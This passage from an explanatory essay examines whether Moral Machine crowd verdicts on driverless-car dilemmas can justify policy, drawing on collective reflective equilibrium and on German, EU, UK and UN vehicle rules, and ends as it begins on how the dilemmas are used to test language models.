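1. Gather public judgments, for example through large surveys or citizens' juries.
2. Screen them. The organisers check that answers do not depend on people's mood, the order of the questions or irrelevant changes of wording. They also check that participants understood the question and had time to think, and that the sample represents the population.
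3. Compare the remaining judgments with several ethical theories, and with established principles and guidelines. A preference gains support from each theory that it fits.
4. Deliberate. Members of the public discuss the question first, where this is feasible. Policymakers then take it up with specialists and the people most affected.
5. Pass the resulting policy to the democratic process.

The table shows how this differs from reflective equilibrium as philosophers usually practise it.

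| | Ordinary reflective equilibrium | CREP |
|---|---|---|
| Whose intuitions? | One competent judge's, in practice usually a philosopher's | The general public's |
| Whose theories? | Mainly those the person already accepts | Those that are widely shared or best justified |
| How much back-and-forth revision? | Repeated | Limited |
| What is the result? | Justified judgments and revised principles | A policy |

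Of these differences, the limited revision matters most. In ordinary reflective equilibrium, the feeling that it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge is a reason to change a theory that permits pushing him. In CREP, policymakers leave the theories as they are and consider how many of them support a given preference. This makes sense for a government, which cannot wait for philosophers to agree before it licenses a car, but it means public verdicts never count as evidence against a theory. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Savulescu (2025) later described modifying theories as well as intuitions, but acknowledged that it is not clear how to decide which to modify.

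### Do the Moral Machine data pass the screen?

Savulescu and colleagues concluded that the answers were close enough to considered judgments. They recognised that the participants had selected themselves and that many were young men, but were reassured by the size of the dataset and the fact that no demographic group reversed any of the nine preferences. On framing, they argued that the results were the same for participants who used only pictures and those who used only text.

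Their account of the site is mistaken. Every visitor saw the drawings, and the effects were larger among those who also opened the written descriptions. Visitors chose whether to open them, so the comparison was not a proper experiment on framing.

Even if the text and picture versions had agreed perfectly, comparing them would have tested only one kind of change in presentation, because both made visitors choose between two outcomes. When Bigman and Gray allowed people to ask for equal treatment, large majorities did so for gender, fitness and status. If CREP's screen requires preferences to be robust to changes in presentation, these three preferences should fail at the second step. The preference for saving more lives passes, and the preference for the young is doubtful, since the majority view on age changed with the wording. A defender could reply that adding an answer changes the question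 and not just its presentation. But lawmakers can leave gender out of a rule, so a survey meant to advise them should have included that option.

The screen also requires participants to understand the case as the researchers meant it. Baderin notes that people who aren't used to thought experiments may adjust them to fit what they think would really happen. For example, they may doubt that the man on the footbridge is heavy enough to stop the trolley. Some researchers therefore ask participants to suspend disbelief and exclude those who say they couldn't. The Moral Machine had no such check. A visitor who assumed that the passengers had airbags would have had a reason to spare the pedestrians, one the researchers did not intend.

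CREP also compares people's stated judgments with their behaviour. Savulescu and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end the pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, while over 90% of women who receive that diagnosis do so. They suggest studying behaviour on a small scale and using the results to correct large surveys. This is a good way to improve forecasts of what people will do, but it is less suitable for moral judgments, because people sometimes fail to do what they think is right. Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers but did not want to buy one, and correcting their judgment to match what they would buy would produce a rule that protects passengers. Savulescu and colleagues would not want that either, since they say elsewhere in the article that the government could use incentives or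 even coercion if people are reluctant to buy the more ethical car.

#### Can the screening assume the answer?

Rawls recognized that if competent judges are defined as people who accept certain principles, their agreement is no evidence for those principles. He therefore defined competence by traits such as knowledge and open-mindedness, not by a person's verdicts.

Most of CREP's checks avoid this circularity. People who disagree about whether cars should spare women can still agree to discard answers that change with the order of the questions. But Savulescu and colleagues also expect the screening to remove preferences that obviously conflict with every reasonable theory. They add that people who regard disability as a mere difference would see the preference for sparing non-disabled people as prejudice, and might want to remove it before the comparison with theories. Whoever ran the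 screening would then be taking a side in a dispute that CREP is supposed to help resolve.

It would be safer to screen only for causes of error that both sides recognise, and to leave objections to a preference's content for the later steps, where other people can see and challenge them. Rawls followed roughly this order, collecting considered judgments before letting a convincing principle overrule any of them. He hoped, but did not require, that someone could then trace a rejected judgment to a factual mistake or an admitted bias.

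### Three theories applied to the verdicts

To illustrate the third step, Savulescu and colleagues compared several preferences with three theories. They selected the preferences for saving more lives, the young and women, and added disability, which the Moral Machine did not cover. Utilitarians would save the lives likely to contain the most well-being. Kantians, in the paper's rough version, hold that human dignity requires treating everyone equally, without sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others. Contractualists would follow whatever people would choose behind a veil of ignorance.

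| Preference | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Kantian | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives | For | For | Against | Strong claim to shape policy |
| The young | For | For, if the difference is large | Against | Open |
| Women | Against | Against | Against | Rejected |
| Non-disabled people | Depends on the effect on well-being | Perhaps, for very severe disabilities | Against | Open |

#### Gender

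None of the three theories supports sparing women. Kantians would ignore gender because they would ignore every personal feature. A person behind the veil, who might be of either sex, would want an equal chance for both. Utilitarians would ignore gender unless it reliably affected the well-being at stake.

The utilitarian argument is less clear-cut than the other two, because women in most countries live several years longer than men. A utilitarian who favours the young because they have more years left therefore has a small reason to favour women too. The authors could avoid this by counting only large differences in the length or quality of life, as they suggest for age and disability, but a strict utilitarian would also count small ones.

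#### Numbers

The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that someone who can rescue either five people or one should toss a coin, because that gives all six the same 50% chance. In their survey about newborns, Arora and colleagues asked participants whether a lifeboat should go to a sinking vessel with five passengers or to one with a single passenger. Savulescu and colleagues report that 107 of 109 people chose the five and two chose to toss a coin. The original article by Arora and colleagues reports 88 of 90, which is also 98%.

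Participants could have chosen to toss a coin, so forced choice does not explain this result. But the sample was small, and Arora and colleagues warn that participants' answers may be uncritical first responses.

Contractualists reach the same conclusion by a short calculation, which Savulescu sets out. Behind the veil, a person has an equal chance of being each of the six. If the policy is to save the larger group, her chance of surviving is 5/6, or 83%. If the rescuer tosses a coin, it is:

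5/6 × 1/2 + 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/2

She would therefore choose to save the five. The same holds for two people against one, where the chances are 2/3 and 1/2.

On one reading, Kantians would agree with Taurek and toss a coin. On another, which Savulescu and colleagues find in the German ethics code, they would forbid the car from swerving into uninvolved people. Savulescu and colleagues reject the coin toss as wildly inconsistent with public opinion.

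#### Age

Utilitarians would usually save the younger person because she has more life ahead of her. For the contractualist argument, Savulescu imagines one patient aged 20, with about 60 years left, and another aged 60, with about 20 years left. A person behind the veil of ignorance has an even chance of being either patient. If the policy is to save the younger, she can expect 1/2 × 60 = 30 more years. Saving the older would give her an expected 10 years, and tossing a coin would give her 20.

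The public, utilitarians and contractualists favour both saving the young and saving more lives, and Kantians oppose both. Yet Savulescu and colleagues treat the preference for more lives as nearly settled and leave age to further deliberation and research. The two calculations suggest a reason for the difference, although Savulescu and colleagues do not give it. Behind the veil, saving more people raises the chance of survival, which appeals to anyone who wants to live, whereas saving the young leaves that chance at one half and benefits only those who care how many years they get.

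Savulescu and colleagues suggest that age might count only when the difference is large. They cite the lifeboat survey by Arora and colleagues as evidence of what people prefer behind the veil of ignorance. In that survey, two thirds of participants chose to toss a coin between a newborn expected to live 40 years and one expected to live 41. But that question did not involve a veil, and because both patients were newborns, it tested views about remaining years of life rather than current age. The survey repeated only two questions in a veil version, one about disability and one about the chance of survival, and found no significant difference in the answers.

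#### Disability

Whether utilitarians would favour non-disabled people depends on how much particular disabilities reduce well-being, which is disputed. Savulescu and colleagues think that someone behind the veil of ignorance might toss a coin to choose between saving a blind person and a sighted one, but would strongly prefer to save a conscious person over a permanently unconscious one. Savulescu later argued for equal consideration of people who are blind, deaf or paralysed. The case of permanent unconsciousness is clearer but gives little guidance for driverless cars, which would not encounter permanently unconscious people crossing the road.

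### Who chooses the theories?

CREP allows policymakers to choose theories in two ways. They can use the most popular principles, which favours political legitimacy, or the theories that moral philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism. Savulescu and colleagues prefer the second but want a balance, because a policy based on theories unrelated to public opinion would lack legitimacy, while one based on popularity alone would reintroduce widespread prejudice.

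Neither approach determines how to count the theories. The CREP paper treats Kantian ethics as one theory with two readings, and two of its three theories then support saving more lives. If policymakers listed the two readings separately, the theories would split two against two. If they also added John Harris's egalitarianism, which according to Savulescu requires a coin toss between saving one sailor and saving five, three of the five theories would be against saving more lives. CREP permits policymakers to dismiss an intuition that most reasonable theories reject, so they could in principle dismiss one that 98% of people share. They could avoid this by giving popular theories more weight, but they would then be relying on public opinion again.

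The theories may also agree for the same reason. Selfish people with an equal chance of being anyone will choose the policy with the highest average benefit, which also has the highest total benefit when the same people are at risk under every policy. The contractualist calculation is then the same as the utilitarian one, so their agreement provides little more evidence than either theory alone. Contractualists who imagine more cautious choosers get different results. Arora and colleagues describe a disagreement between Peter Singer and Harris about two patients with different prognoses. Singer and his co-authors expect choosers behind the veil of ignorance to favour the patient more likely to survive, while Harris expects them to be averse to risk and prefer a random draw.

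Rawls's work can be used to argue both for and against favouring the young. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, he proposed satisfying as many claims as possible, ranking them only by characteristics relevant to the good in question, and choosing between equal claims by an impartial random method such as drawing cards. If everybody's claim to survive is equally strong, a car that followed these principles would save the most people and choose at random when the numbers were equal. It would not favour the young, whereas the calculation from behind the veil does.

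With enough theories to choose from, policymakers can find support for almost any popular preference. Savulescu considers a choice between saving a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old, each of whom would live another 20 years. The British public preferred the younger patient in similar cases. Utilitarians would have no reason to, so he argues from desert that the younger person has had less of a good life and therefore deserves more. He also mentions philosophers who think death is worst for people who have invested heavily in plans they have not yet fulfilled, which would favour those in their 30s or 40s. These are serious arguments, and Savulescu says he has not settled the question. But a government that looked for theories after seeing the survey results could stop when it found one that agreed with them. It would have less freedom to do this if it published its list of theories before collecting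 the data.

### What do the public's verdicts add?

When every theory rejects a preference, as with gender, public support cannot justify it, and policymakers could have reached the same conclusion without the data. When most theories support a preference and the public shares it, as with saving more lives, the data make the policy more legitimate but do not change it. Public attitudes can change the outcome mainly when the theories are divided. Savulescu and colleagues intend this, since they want those attitudes to matter much more where there is reasonable moral disagreement than where ethicists agree. Yet they write that they have no "ready recipe" for handling a widespread intuition that some theories support and others reject. CREP therefore gives less guidance in these cases than in the others, even though these are where the data are supposed to matter most.

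Even if moral theories can veto some rules, the public can still have a good deal to decide. Savulescu uses speed limits as an example. Safety and the environment favour a lower limit, while economic efficiency, freedom and pleasure favour a higher one. A limit of 100 km/h in a crowded city centre with school crossings is wrong, but the Australian state of Victoria sets its limit at 100 km/h and neighbouring New South Wales at 110, and neither need be mistaken. Within such a range, a society can reasonably choose according to its values. Some crash rules might be similar. Theories could rule out choosing by gender, for example, and the public could decide whether a car should stay on course or choose at random when the numbers are equal, which Moral Machine participants were not asked.

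A referendum would let the public decide more directly. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu (2026) compare a referendum with CREP as ways to decide whether personal responsibility for health should affect how a health service allocates its resources. They argue that a referendum gives a coarse answer that leaves out people's reasoning and risks a tyranny of the majority. CREP can show under what conditions people hold an opinion and why, screen out prejudice, and make constructive use of disagreement. They conclude that CREP can provide stronger legitimacy.

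The Moral Machine has some of the same weaknesses as a referendum. It measured how preferences depend on circumstances, such as whether a child is jaywalking, but it didn't record people's reasons. A referendum does have the advantage that every eligible citizen gets a vote and anyone can understand how the count decided the result. Under CREP, officials and experts decide which judgments to discard, and someone whose opinion they discard as prejudice may not feel consulted at all. Elected representatives can reject the policy at the last step, which gives her some protection.

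### From cars to ventilators

Savulescu extends the approach to the ventilator shortages of the Covid-19 pandemic, using a decision procedure he and his colleagues published in 2020. Its compulsory first step aims to save the most people by considering how much a ventilator would improve each patient's chance of survival and how long the patient would need it. If ten patients have a 20% chance of surviving with a ventilator and ten others have an 80% chance, treating the second group saves eight people instead of two. If one group needs ventilators for six weeks and another for two, the same machines can save three times as many people from the second group.

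If there are still too few ventilators, a hospital can add steps that reflect its values, such as holding a lottery or considering age, the expected length and quality of life, or responsibility for the illness. The group made only the first step compulsory because saving more lives was the strongest relevant preference in the Moral Machine data and, in their judgment, the least controversial.

In this real case, Moral Machine verdicts helped justify a rule in another field, but the case doesn't test the whole procedure. Savulescu says that the group surveyed public opinion extensively but did not try to make it cohere with theories. Extending verdicts about cars to ventilators also needs support, because visitors to the site compared deaths that were certain, while the hospital has to compare probabilities. Surveys about intensive care provide some support, since participants generally preferred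 to save patients with a higher chance of survival or a shorter need for treatment. But opinion was divided when the difference was tiny. In Arora and colleagues' survey, only 52.7% chose an infant with a 51% chance of survival over one with a 49% chance. A hospital that applied the first step strictly would always choose the infant with the 51% chance, despite this division.

### Letting the verdicts change the principles

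Baderin would give the public's verdicts more influence over the theories themselves. She argues that the public should supply the judgments about cases, while philosophers supply the principles and reconcile the two. Her reason, which is close to Rawls's last condition, is that philosophers know which verdict their theory requires, and some have built careers on that theory, so their reactions to a case are poor evidence for it. Scientists deal with a similar problem by having people who do not know an experiment's purpose classify the observations. On this argument, it is an advantage that most Moral Machine visitors had no theory to defend.

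Baderin is more doubtful about asking the public for principles, because most people do not hold anything as systematic as a moral theory, and their general and particular opinions often conflict. In one study, people rejected the principle that someone can deserve extra rewards for talents they were lucky to have, but when they read about particular talented people, they tended to say those people deserved more. She takes this as a sign that people respond to the case itself.

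Baderin's version, unlike CREP, expects philosophers to be willing to adjust their principles to public judgments. She thinks a philosopher who consistently refuses is not serious about reflective equilibrium. The lifeboat result would then be a reason to doubt Taurek's theory, whereas in CREP it only helps other theories outvote his. Baderin would start from the majority's judgment and give it less weight the more people disagree, so the 75% of verdicts that spared the young would be a weaker reason to revise a theory than the 98% who saved five people. But she is looking for moral truth and leaves political legitimacy aside, so a government would still need democratic approval for a rule reached this way.

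*Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) also proposes revising both principles and intuitions. Researchers write moral principles as logic, formulas or code, and measure the intuitions of representative samples of experts and the public. They compare the two on test cases, from toy examples to simulations of real decisions. Where the two conflict, they change one or the other and test again. Suppose a kidney-exchange algorithm gives priority to patients in better general health. A test might show that it disadvantages poorer patients, who tend to have more illnesses, and the researchers would then revise the algorithm.

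The same process could improve the model that Noothigattu and colleagues built, which cannot make an exception for children who jaywalk. If a representative survey found that people do excuse children, the researchers would have to decide whether to add that exception or treat the public's leniency as a mistake. To decide, they would need people's reasons, which the Moral Machine site did not collect.

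*Computational ethics* also raises the possibility of programming machines with what the public would believe without ignorance, inattention, excessive emotion or bias. For kidney allocation, researchers would first ask people which features should count, as Freedman and colleagues did, and then estimate the weights. They would adjust those weights using experiments on what unbiased participants choose. Asking the same first question about driverless cars would probably have removed gender, fitness and status before anyone calculated weights for them.

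This corrects people by standards they already accept, so it is easier to defend to them than a veto by philosophers. It would not remove a prejudice that people hold sincerely and would call morally relevant if asked, so a comparison with theories would still be useful. Awad and colleagues leave open what should happen when experts and the public continue to disagree. Their example is the German commission that prohibited driverless cars from choosing victims by age, although surveys had found the public typically willing to spare the young.

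## What rules have been written for driverless cars, and did public verdicts shape them?

A few months after the Moral Machine went online in 2016, the German government appointed an ethics commission to write rules for driverless cars. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the commission, and its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. They went on test drives and questioned outside experts, but did not survey the public. They could not have used the Moral Machine's results, which came out more than a year after their June 2017 report.

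### The German code

The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains 20 rules, of which rules 7 and 9 bear most directly on the Moral Machine. Rule 7 requires a car to accept harm to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although it allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries. The rule also forbids those who create a traffic risk from sacrificing people who have no part in it.

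| German rule | Moral Machine verdicts, by country | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|
| People before animals | Spared humans over pets in 65–85% | Yes |
| No distinction by age | Spared the young in 70–80% | No |
| No distinction by gender or physical constitution | Spared women in 50–65%, fitter people in 53–63% | No, but the preferences were weak |
| Fewer injuries in general, but no offsetting of victims | Spared the larger group in 70–80% | Partly |
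| No sacrifice of uninvolved people | Stayed on course in 50–55% | The rule is much stricter |

The commission had doubts even about rule 7. A car that hits a road tanker to avoid injuring someone might cause an oil spill that harms many more people. The commission still adopted the rule because engineers could implement it and it would reduce harm in most cases.

The commission's rules and public verdicts conflict most sharply over age. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interviewer asked Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, whether a car should hit a child or an older person. The headline, "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies", gives the commission's position. But the rule against considering age conflicts more with forced-choice verdicts than with public opinion as a whole, since most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars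 to disregard age when given that option.

#### Numbers and uninvolved people

The commission's reasoning about the number of lives at stake starts from a 2006 judgment by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The case concerned the Aviation Security Act, which would have allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this treats those sacrificed as mere instruments.

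The Ethics Commission distinguished that case from software written in advance, when nobody knows who the victims will be. If a program reduces the risk to every road user equally, it is at that point in the interest of everyone, including the people it later fails to save. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone although it harms a few people who can't be identified beforehand. The argument resembles reasoning behind a veil of ignorance, which usually favours saving the greater number.

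Yet the commission refused to draw that conclusion. It said that a car heading for five people may not swerve and kill one person on the pavement. If several people are already in danger and the car can save only some of them, it seemed reasonable to save as many as possible, but the members could not agree on this and asked for further study. German legal thinking therefore gives great weight to whether the car endangers someone who was safe. Visitors to the Moral Machine gave the least weight of any factor to the nearest equivalent, whether the car stays on course or swerves.

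The commission also departed from earlier survey results on sacrificing passengers. It considered a car on a mountain road that can avoid several children only by driving over a cliff. A driver could choose to give up his own life, but the commission thought that making this choice for him in advance would be paternalistic, and that nobody may impose a duty of self-sacrifice. Most of Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents had approved of such a sacrifice. The commission listed their article in its bibliography but argued from human dignity and did not mention the survey results.

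### From the code to German law

The government adopted an action plan in August 2017 to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. In 2021 parliament added provisions on driverless cars to the Road Traffic Act, which dates from 1909. The official text, Gesetze im Internet's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), includes amendments up to May 2026 and still contains the clause on weighing lives. Under section 1e, a driverless car needs an accident-avoidance system that does three things:

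- It aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it considers how important each is and gives human life the highest priority.
- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it provides for "keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale", or no further weighting by personal features.

The manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the car meets these requirements before the Federal Motor Transport Authority grants an operating permit. Engineers can easily satisfy the last requirement because they only have to leave something out. A rule that favoured children would require the car to recognise a child reliably in the last second before a crash.

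The clause omits the commission's rules against offsetting victims against one another and sacrificing uninvolved people, and it doesn't settle whether a car should hit one person rather than three. The duty to reduce harm points towards hitting one, but the constitutional court's reasoning might count against it if that person was not already in danger. Elsewhere, the section requires the car to refuse and stop safely if the person supervising it remotely orders a manoeuvre that would endanger uninvolved people.

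The German government explained the clause in its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021). The explanation relies on the ethics commission and on the constitutional guarantees of human dignity, life and physical integrity. It cites no survey, although the Moral Machine's results had been available for more than two years. The government also argued against regulating particular dilemmas because any list of cases would be incomplete, so a general rule would give programmers a better framework.

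### The European Union

An expert group appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* in 2020. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's designers, chaired the group, but none of its 20 recommendations would have cars favour the young, women or people of higher status.

The group doubted that anyone could regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. It proposed judging how cars distribute risk across all their driving. On this view, a car's behaviour in a crash is acceptable if it follows from a continuous effort to make roads safer and reduce inequalities between categories of road users. For example, cyclists suffer far more harm in collisions than people in cars, which would justify leaving them more room.

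These recommendations were not binding, but the EU's 2022 regulation on approving driverless systems is. It requires manufacturers to show that a system is free of unreasonable safety risks to passengers and other road users. The technical requirements in Annex II also include a rule very like the German one: when a risk to one life or another is unavoidable, the system may not value people differently based on their personal characteristics. It also may not put the lives of people inside the car above the lives of those outside.

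The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*. German law now accepts an approval under the EU regulation as an alternative to a German operating permit. A rule that a 14-member commission wrote without a survey is therefore now one of the conditions for selling driverless cars across the EU.

### Britain and the United Nations

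Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. It requires the government to publish safety principles and to aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Department for Transport published ten draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026) and took comments until September. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* reports that the first operational parts of the Act have taken effect and provide a legal basis for driverless taxi and bus services. The government expects to complete the framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

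The British draft has no rule about whom to spare. Under its sixth principle, cars should minimise risk to passengers and other road users and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. Under the seventh, they should be considerate around people at greater risk, including children, older adults and disabled people. Age can therefore influence how a car drives before any danger arises, for example by making it slow down near a school. This differs from using age to choose a victim, because the main downside of slowing down is a longer journey.

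The draft uses public opinion, though it cites no dilemma data. The government commissioned six workshops in three places, where members of the public discussed what safe driving means. Participants gave the careful-and-competent standard moderate support, and more once they understood that it was higher than the standard of an average driver. They tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, rather than accident statistics, as did most respondents to an earlier call for evidence. The draft's principles also describe behaviour.

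The government proposed a "careful and competent" standard even though *Automated vehicles* also cites research by DG Cities, a consultancy, which found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. It chose the lower standard because nobody had defined a higher one in measurable terms and because it feared that going beyond international rules would delay the cars.

A UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as Regulation 185, and the British government expects it to come into force in early 2027. Manufacturers have to run a safety management system and present a safety case, a structured argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk, backed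 by evidence from simulations, test tracks and real roads. The regulation requires the car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and public verdicts on dilemmas play no part in that standard.

The Moral Machine's effect on these rules is therefore hard to find. The German commission had already reached the views it shares with the public verdicts, such as putting humans before animals, when the results appeared. After the results were public, German and EU lawmakers kept rules that conflict with them, such as the one on age.

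### Are fatal dilemmas the wrong cases?

Many critics think regulators were right to ignore the dilemmas, because they leave out most of what makes driving decisions difficult. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids point out three differences between programming a car and solving a trolley problem:

- A bystander at a switch decides alone and at once. Manufacturers, regulators and others decide together, long before any crash.
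- Trolley problems set aside questions of moral and legal responsibility. Anyone who programs a car has to face them.
- The bystander knows exactly what each choice will do. A car has only estimates.

The last difference matters most for the Moral Machine's data, which cover only deaths that are certain to happen. A real car might estimate a 60% chance that the object ahead is a person, a 30% chance of hitting it after braking, and an unknown chance of killing it. The German commission also accepted this point and wrote that no existing system could gather the information that textbook cases assume.

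Johannes Himmelreich, in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), adds that these dilemmas rest on assumptions that are in tension, because the car must have too little control to avoid killing someone but enough to choose the victim. He would rather study ordinary situations, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing with a limited view. Slowing to walking pace there is slightly safer than barely slowing, but it holds up traffic and can make people late for work. The stakes are small each time, but a fleet of cars makes this decision millions of times.

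Noah Goodall similarly proposes in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016) that driverless cars handle uncertain harms as engineers already do, by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its severity. This removes the need for certainty about what will happen, but someone still has to decide how bad each outcome is.

These objections are strong against programming a car directly from the verdicts, because a preference for sparing one labelled person over another doesn't help decide how much risk to accept at a crossing. The objections are weaker against using the verdicts to learn which features people think are relevant, because someone who thinks gender is irrelevant when death is certain is unlikely to think it relevant when the risk of death is small.

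### One driver or a whole fleet

The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques argues in *Why the Moral Machine Is a Monster* (2019) that the site asked visitors what a car should do in one crash, while software applies the same rule everywhere and so works like a policy. A choice that looks tolerable in one emergency can be seriously unjust as a policy, because it makes the same kinds of people less safe every time they go out.

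Suppose there are 1,000 crashes in which the car must kill either a man or a woman. If human drivers spared the woman 55% of the time, 550 men and 450 women would die. If every car followed the majority's preference, all 1,000 victims would be men, even though nobody's preferences had changed. Choosing to spare the woman in one Moral Machine dilemma does not mean that a visitor wants this result.

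The criticism is less damaging to the preference for saving more lives. A policy of saving the larger group lowers the average person's risk, which is roughly the German commission's vaccination argument. People who usually walk alone may benefit less than people who walk in groups, but no one would lose every time because of who they are.

Researchers can also ask people about policies rather than single crashes. When Bigman and Gray asked how driverless cars in general should treat men and women, a large majority wanted the cars to disregard gender. This supports Jaques, though their survey also offered an extra answer, which probably explains much of the difference from the Moral Machine's results. Her argument is a stronger objection to the question the Moral Machine asked than to consulting the public.

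### Testing ordinary driving instead

Julian De Freitas and colleagues argue in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020) that the dilemmas are too rare to guide policy, and that a car could not reliably recognise one or carry out its choice. In *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (2021), they propose extending tests on the rules of the road to check whether cars show common sense in realistic situations. Like the dilemmas, well-designed tests of this kind could reveal how a system sets its priorities.

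The German bill describes some situations of this kind. In one, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, and the only way past is across a solid line. Human drivers check for oncoming traffic and go round. A driverless car that always obeyed the line would wait indefinitely, so the law allows it to propose a manoeuvre for its human supervisor to approve. A traffic light stuck on red raises the same problem. In both cases the car has to decide when a rule no longer serves its purpose, which is difficult even when nobody has to die.

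*Automated vehicles* describes a set of skills for driverless cars that British officials adapted from the framework driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering comparing driverless cars with drivers good enough to train as examiners. But a car could pass such tests and still divide risk between people in a way that many would reject.

### How a car can plan by risk

In *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023), Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp show how a car could deliberately divide risk among road users. Their software generates many paths the car could take over the next few seconds and predicts where other road users might move. For each path, it estimates the probability of hitting each person and the harm a collision would cause, then multiplies the two to get that person's risk.

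The software then compares the paths using five principles: keep the total risk low, give priority to whoever is worst off, treat people equally, account for who is responsible for the danger, and stay below a maximum acceptable risk. The researchers tested it in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. The software does not need information about anyone's gender or status, and it applies to everyday driving as well as emergencies.

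But the principles can recommend different paths, so someone has to decide how much each principle counts. In a simplified example with only two principles, one path keeps the car close to a cyclist, and the other leaves the cyclist more room but brings the car nearer to oncoming traffic. The risks are given as chances of death in a million.

| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Total | Difference |
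|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Further from the cyclist | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

Let the car choose the path with the lower score, where w is the weight given to equality:

score = total risk + w × difference in risk

If w is 0, the scores are 6 and 8, and the car stays close to the cyclist. If w is 1, they are 10 and 8, and the car moves away. The decision changes at w = 0.5, where both paths score 8. The weight w expresses how much extra risk is worth accepting for a more equal distribution, so measurements of speed or braking distance cannot determine its right value.

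The effect is too small to notice in a single manoeuvre, but it adds up across a fleet. Over ten million such manoeuvres, the first path would kill about 10 passengers and 50 cyclists, and the second would kill about 40 of each. A manufacturer that set w above 0.5 would save ten cyclists, but 30 more passengers would die.

The calculation supports Awad and colleagues' point that ordinary driving involves the same trade-off, even when every individual risk is tiny. This is the best reply to the claim that planning by risk makes the dilemmas obsolete. Even rare fatal dilemmas need some rule, because a car with no explicit rule will still do something. Planning by risk does have the advantage of making many personal features unnecessary. Age is harder to eliminate, because an older person is more likely to die in the same collision. A planner that estimated harm accurately might therefore steer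 away from older people, and it is unclear whether German law would count this as weighting by a personal feature.

### Asking the public about realistic traffic

Surveys could help set a weight like w, but only if they include questions about risk. Björn Meder and colleagues asked such questions in two experiments with 1,638 people, reported in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (2019). In the first, a car could brake in its lane or swerve, and either might lead to a collision with another road user. Some participants learned the probabilities, while others learned only that a collision was possible.

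Participants' preferences changed considerably with the stated probabilities, but less when the probabilities were unknown. They still tended to favour staying in the lane. In the second experiment, participants learned that the car had hit someone, which affected their opinion of its decision less if it had stayed in its lane. People may therefore react badly to a planner that swerves whenever doing so slightly lowers its estimate of total risk. The Moral Machine could not have revealed this because the deaths in its scenarios were certain.

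In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024), Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl showed a representative sample of Germans interactive pictures of ordinary traffic and asked how a driverless car should behave as it passed other road users. The answers differed significantly from how a car would behave if it only minimised the chance of a collision, so people also seem to consider how severe a collision would be and for whom.

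Participants were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit others. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the gap between approving of self-sacrificing cars and buying them may be smaller when passengers face a small risk instead of certain death. That is plausible, since people already accept small risks whenever they drive. But the participants faced no real risk when they answered the survey, and the sample came from one country.

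Dario Cecchini and colleagues propose going further in *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios* (2023). They would use virtual reality to show people everyday, low-stakes traffic situations, varying the driver's intentions and conduct as well as the outcome. Someone who speeds to get a sick passenger to hospital and someone who speeds for fun may cause the same accident, but most people would judge them differently. The Moral Machine could not record this difference because its scenarios included no reason for the trip.

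## What happens when crowd verdicts are used to test or train language models?

The Moral Machine had little visible effect on traffic law, but AI researchers use its dilemmas to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They measure how closely the models' answers match those of the site's visitors. Other researchers train models on similar verdicts, so that the crowd's preferences become part of the system.

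### How the test works

In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. He generated 50,000 dilemmas using the Moral Machine site's method and described each one in words because the models could not process images. GPT-4 was expensive to run, so he gave it only 10,000. Each prompt presented two outcomes, and the model had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2".

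Takemoto then calculated the same nine effects (AMCEs) for each model that Awad and colleagues had calculated for people. If h₁ to h₉ are the human effects and m₁ to m₉ the model's, the distance between them is:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

A distance of 0 means that all nine averages match. Researchers call a short distance "alignment" with human preferences.

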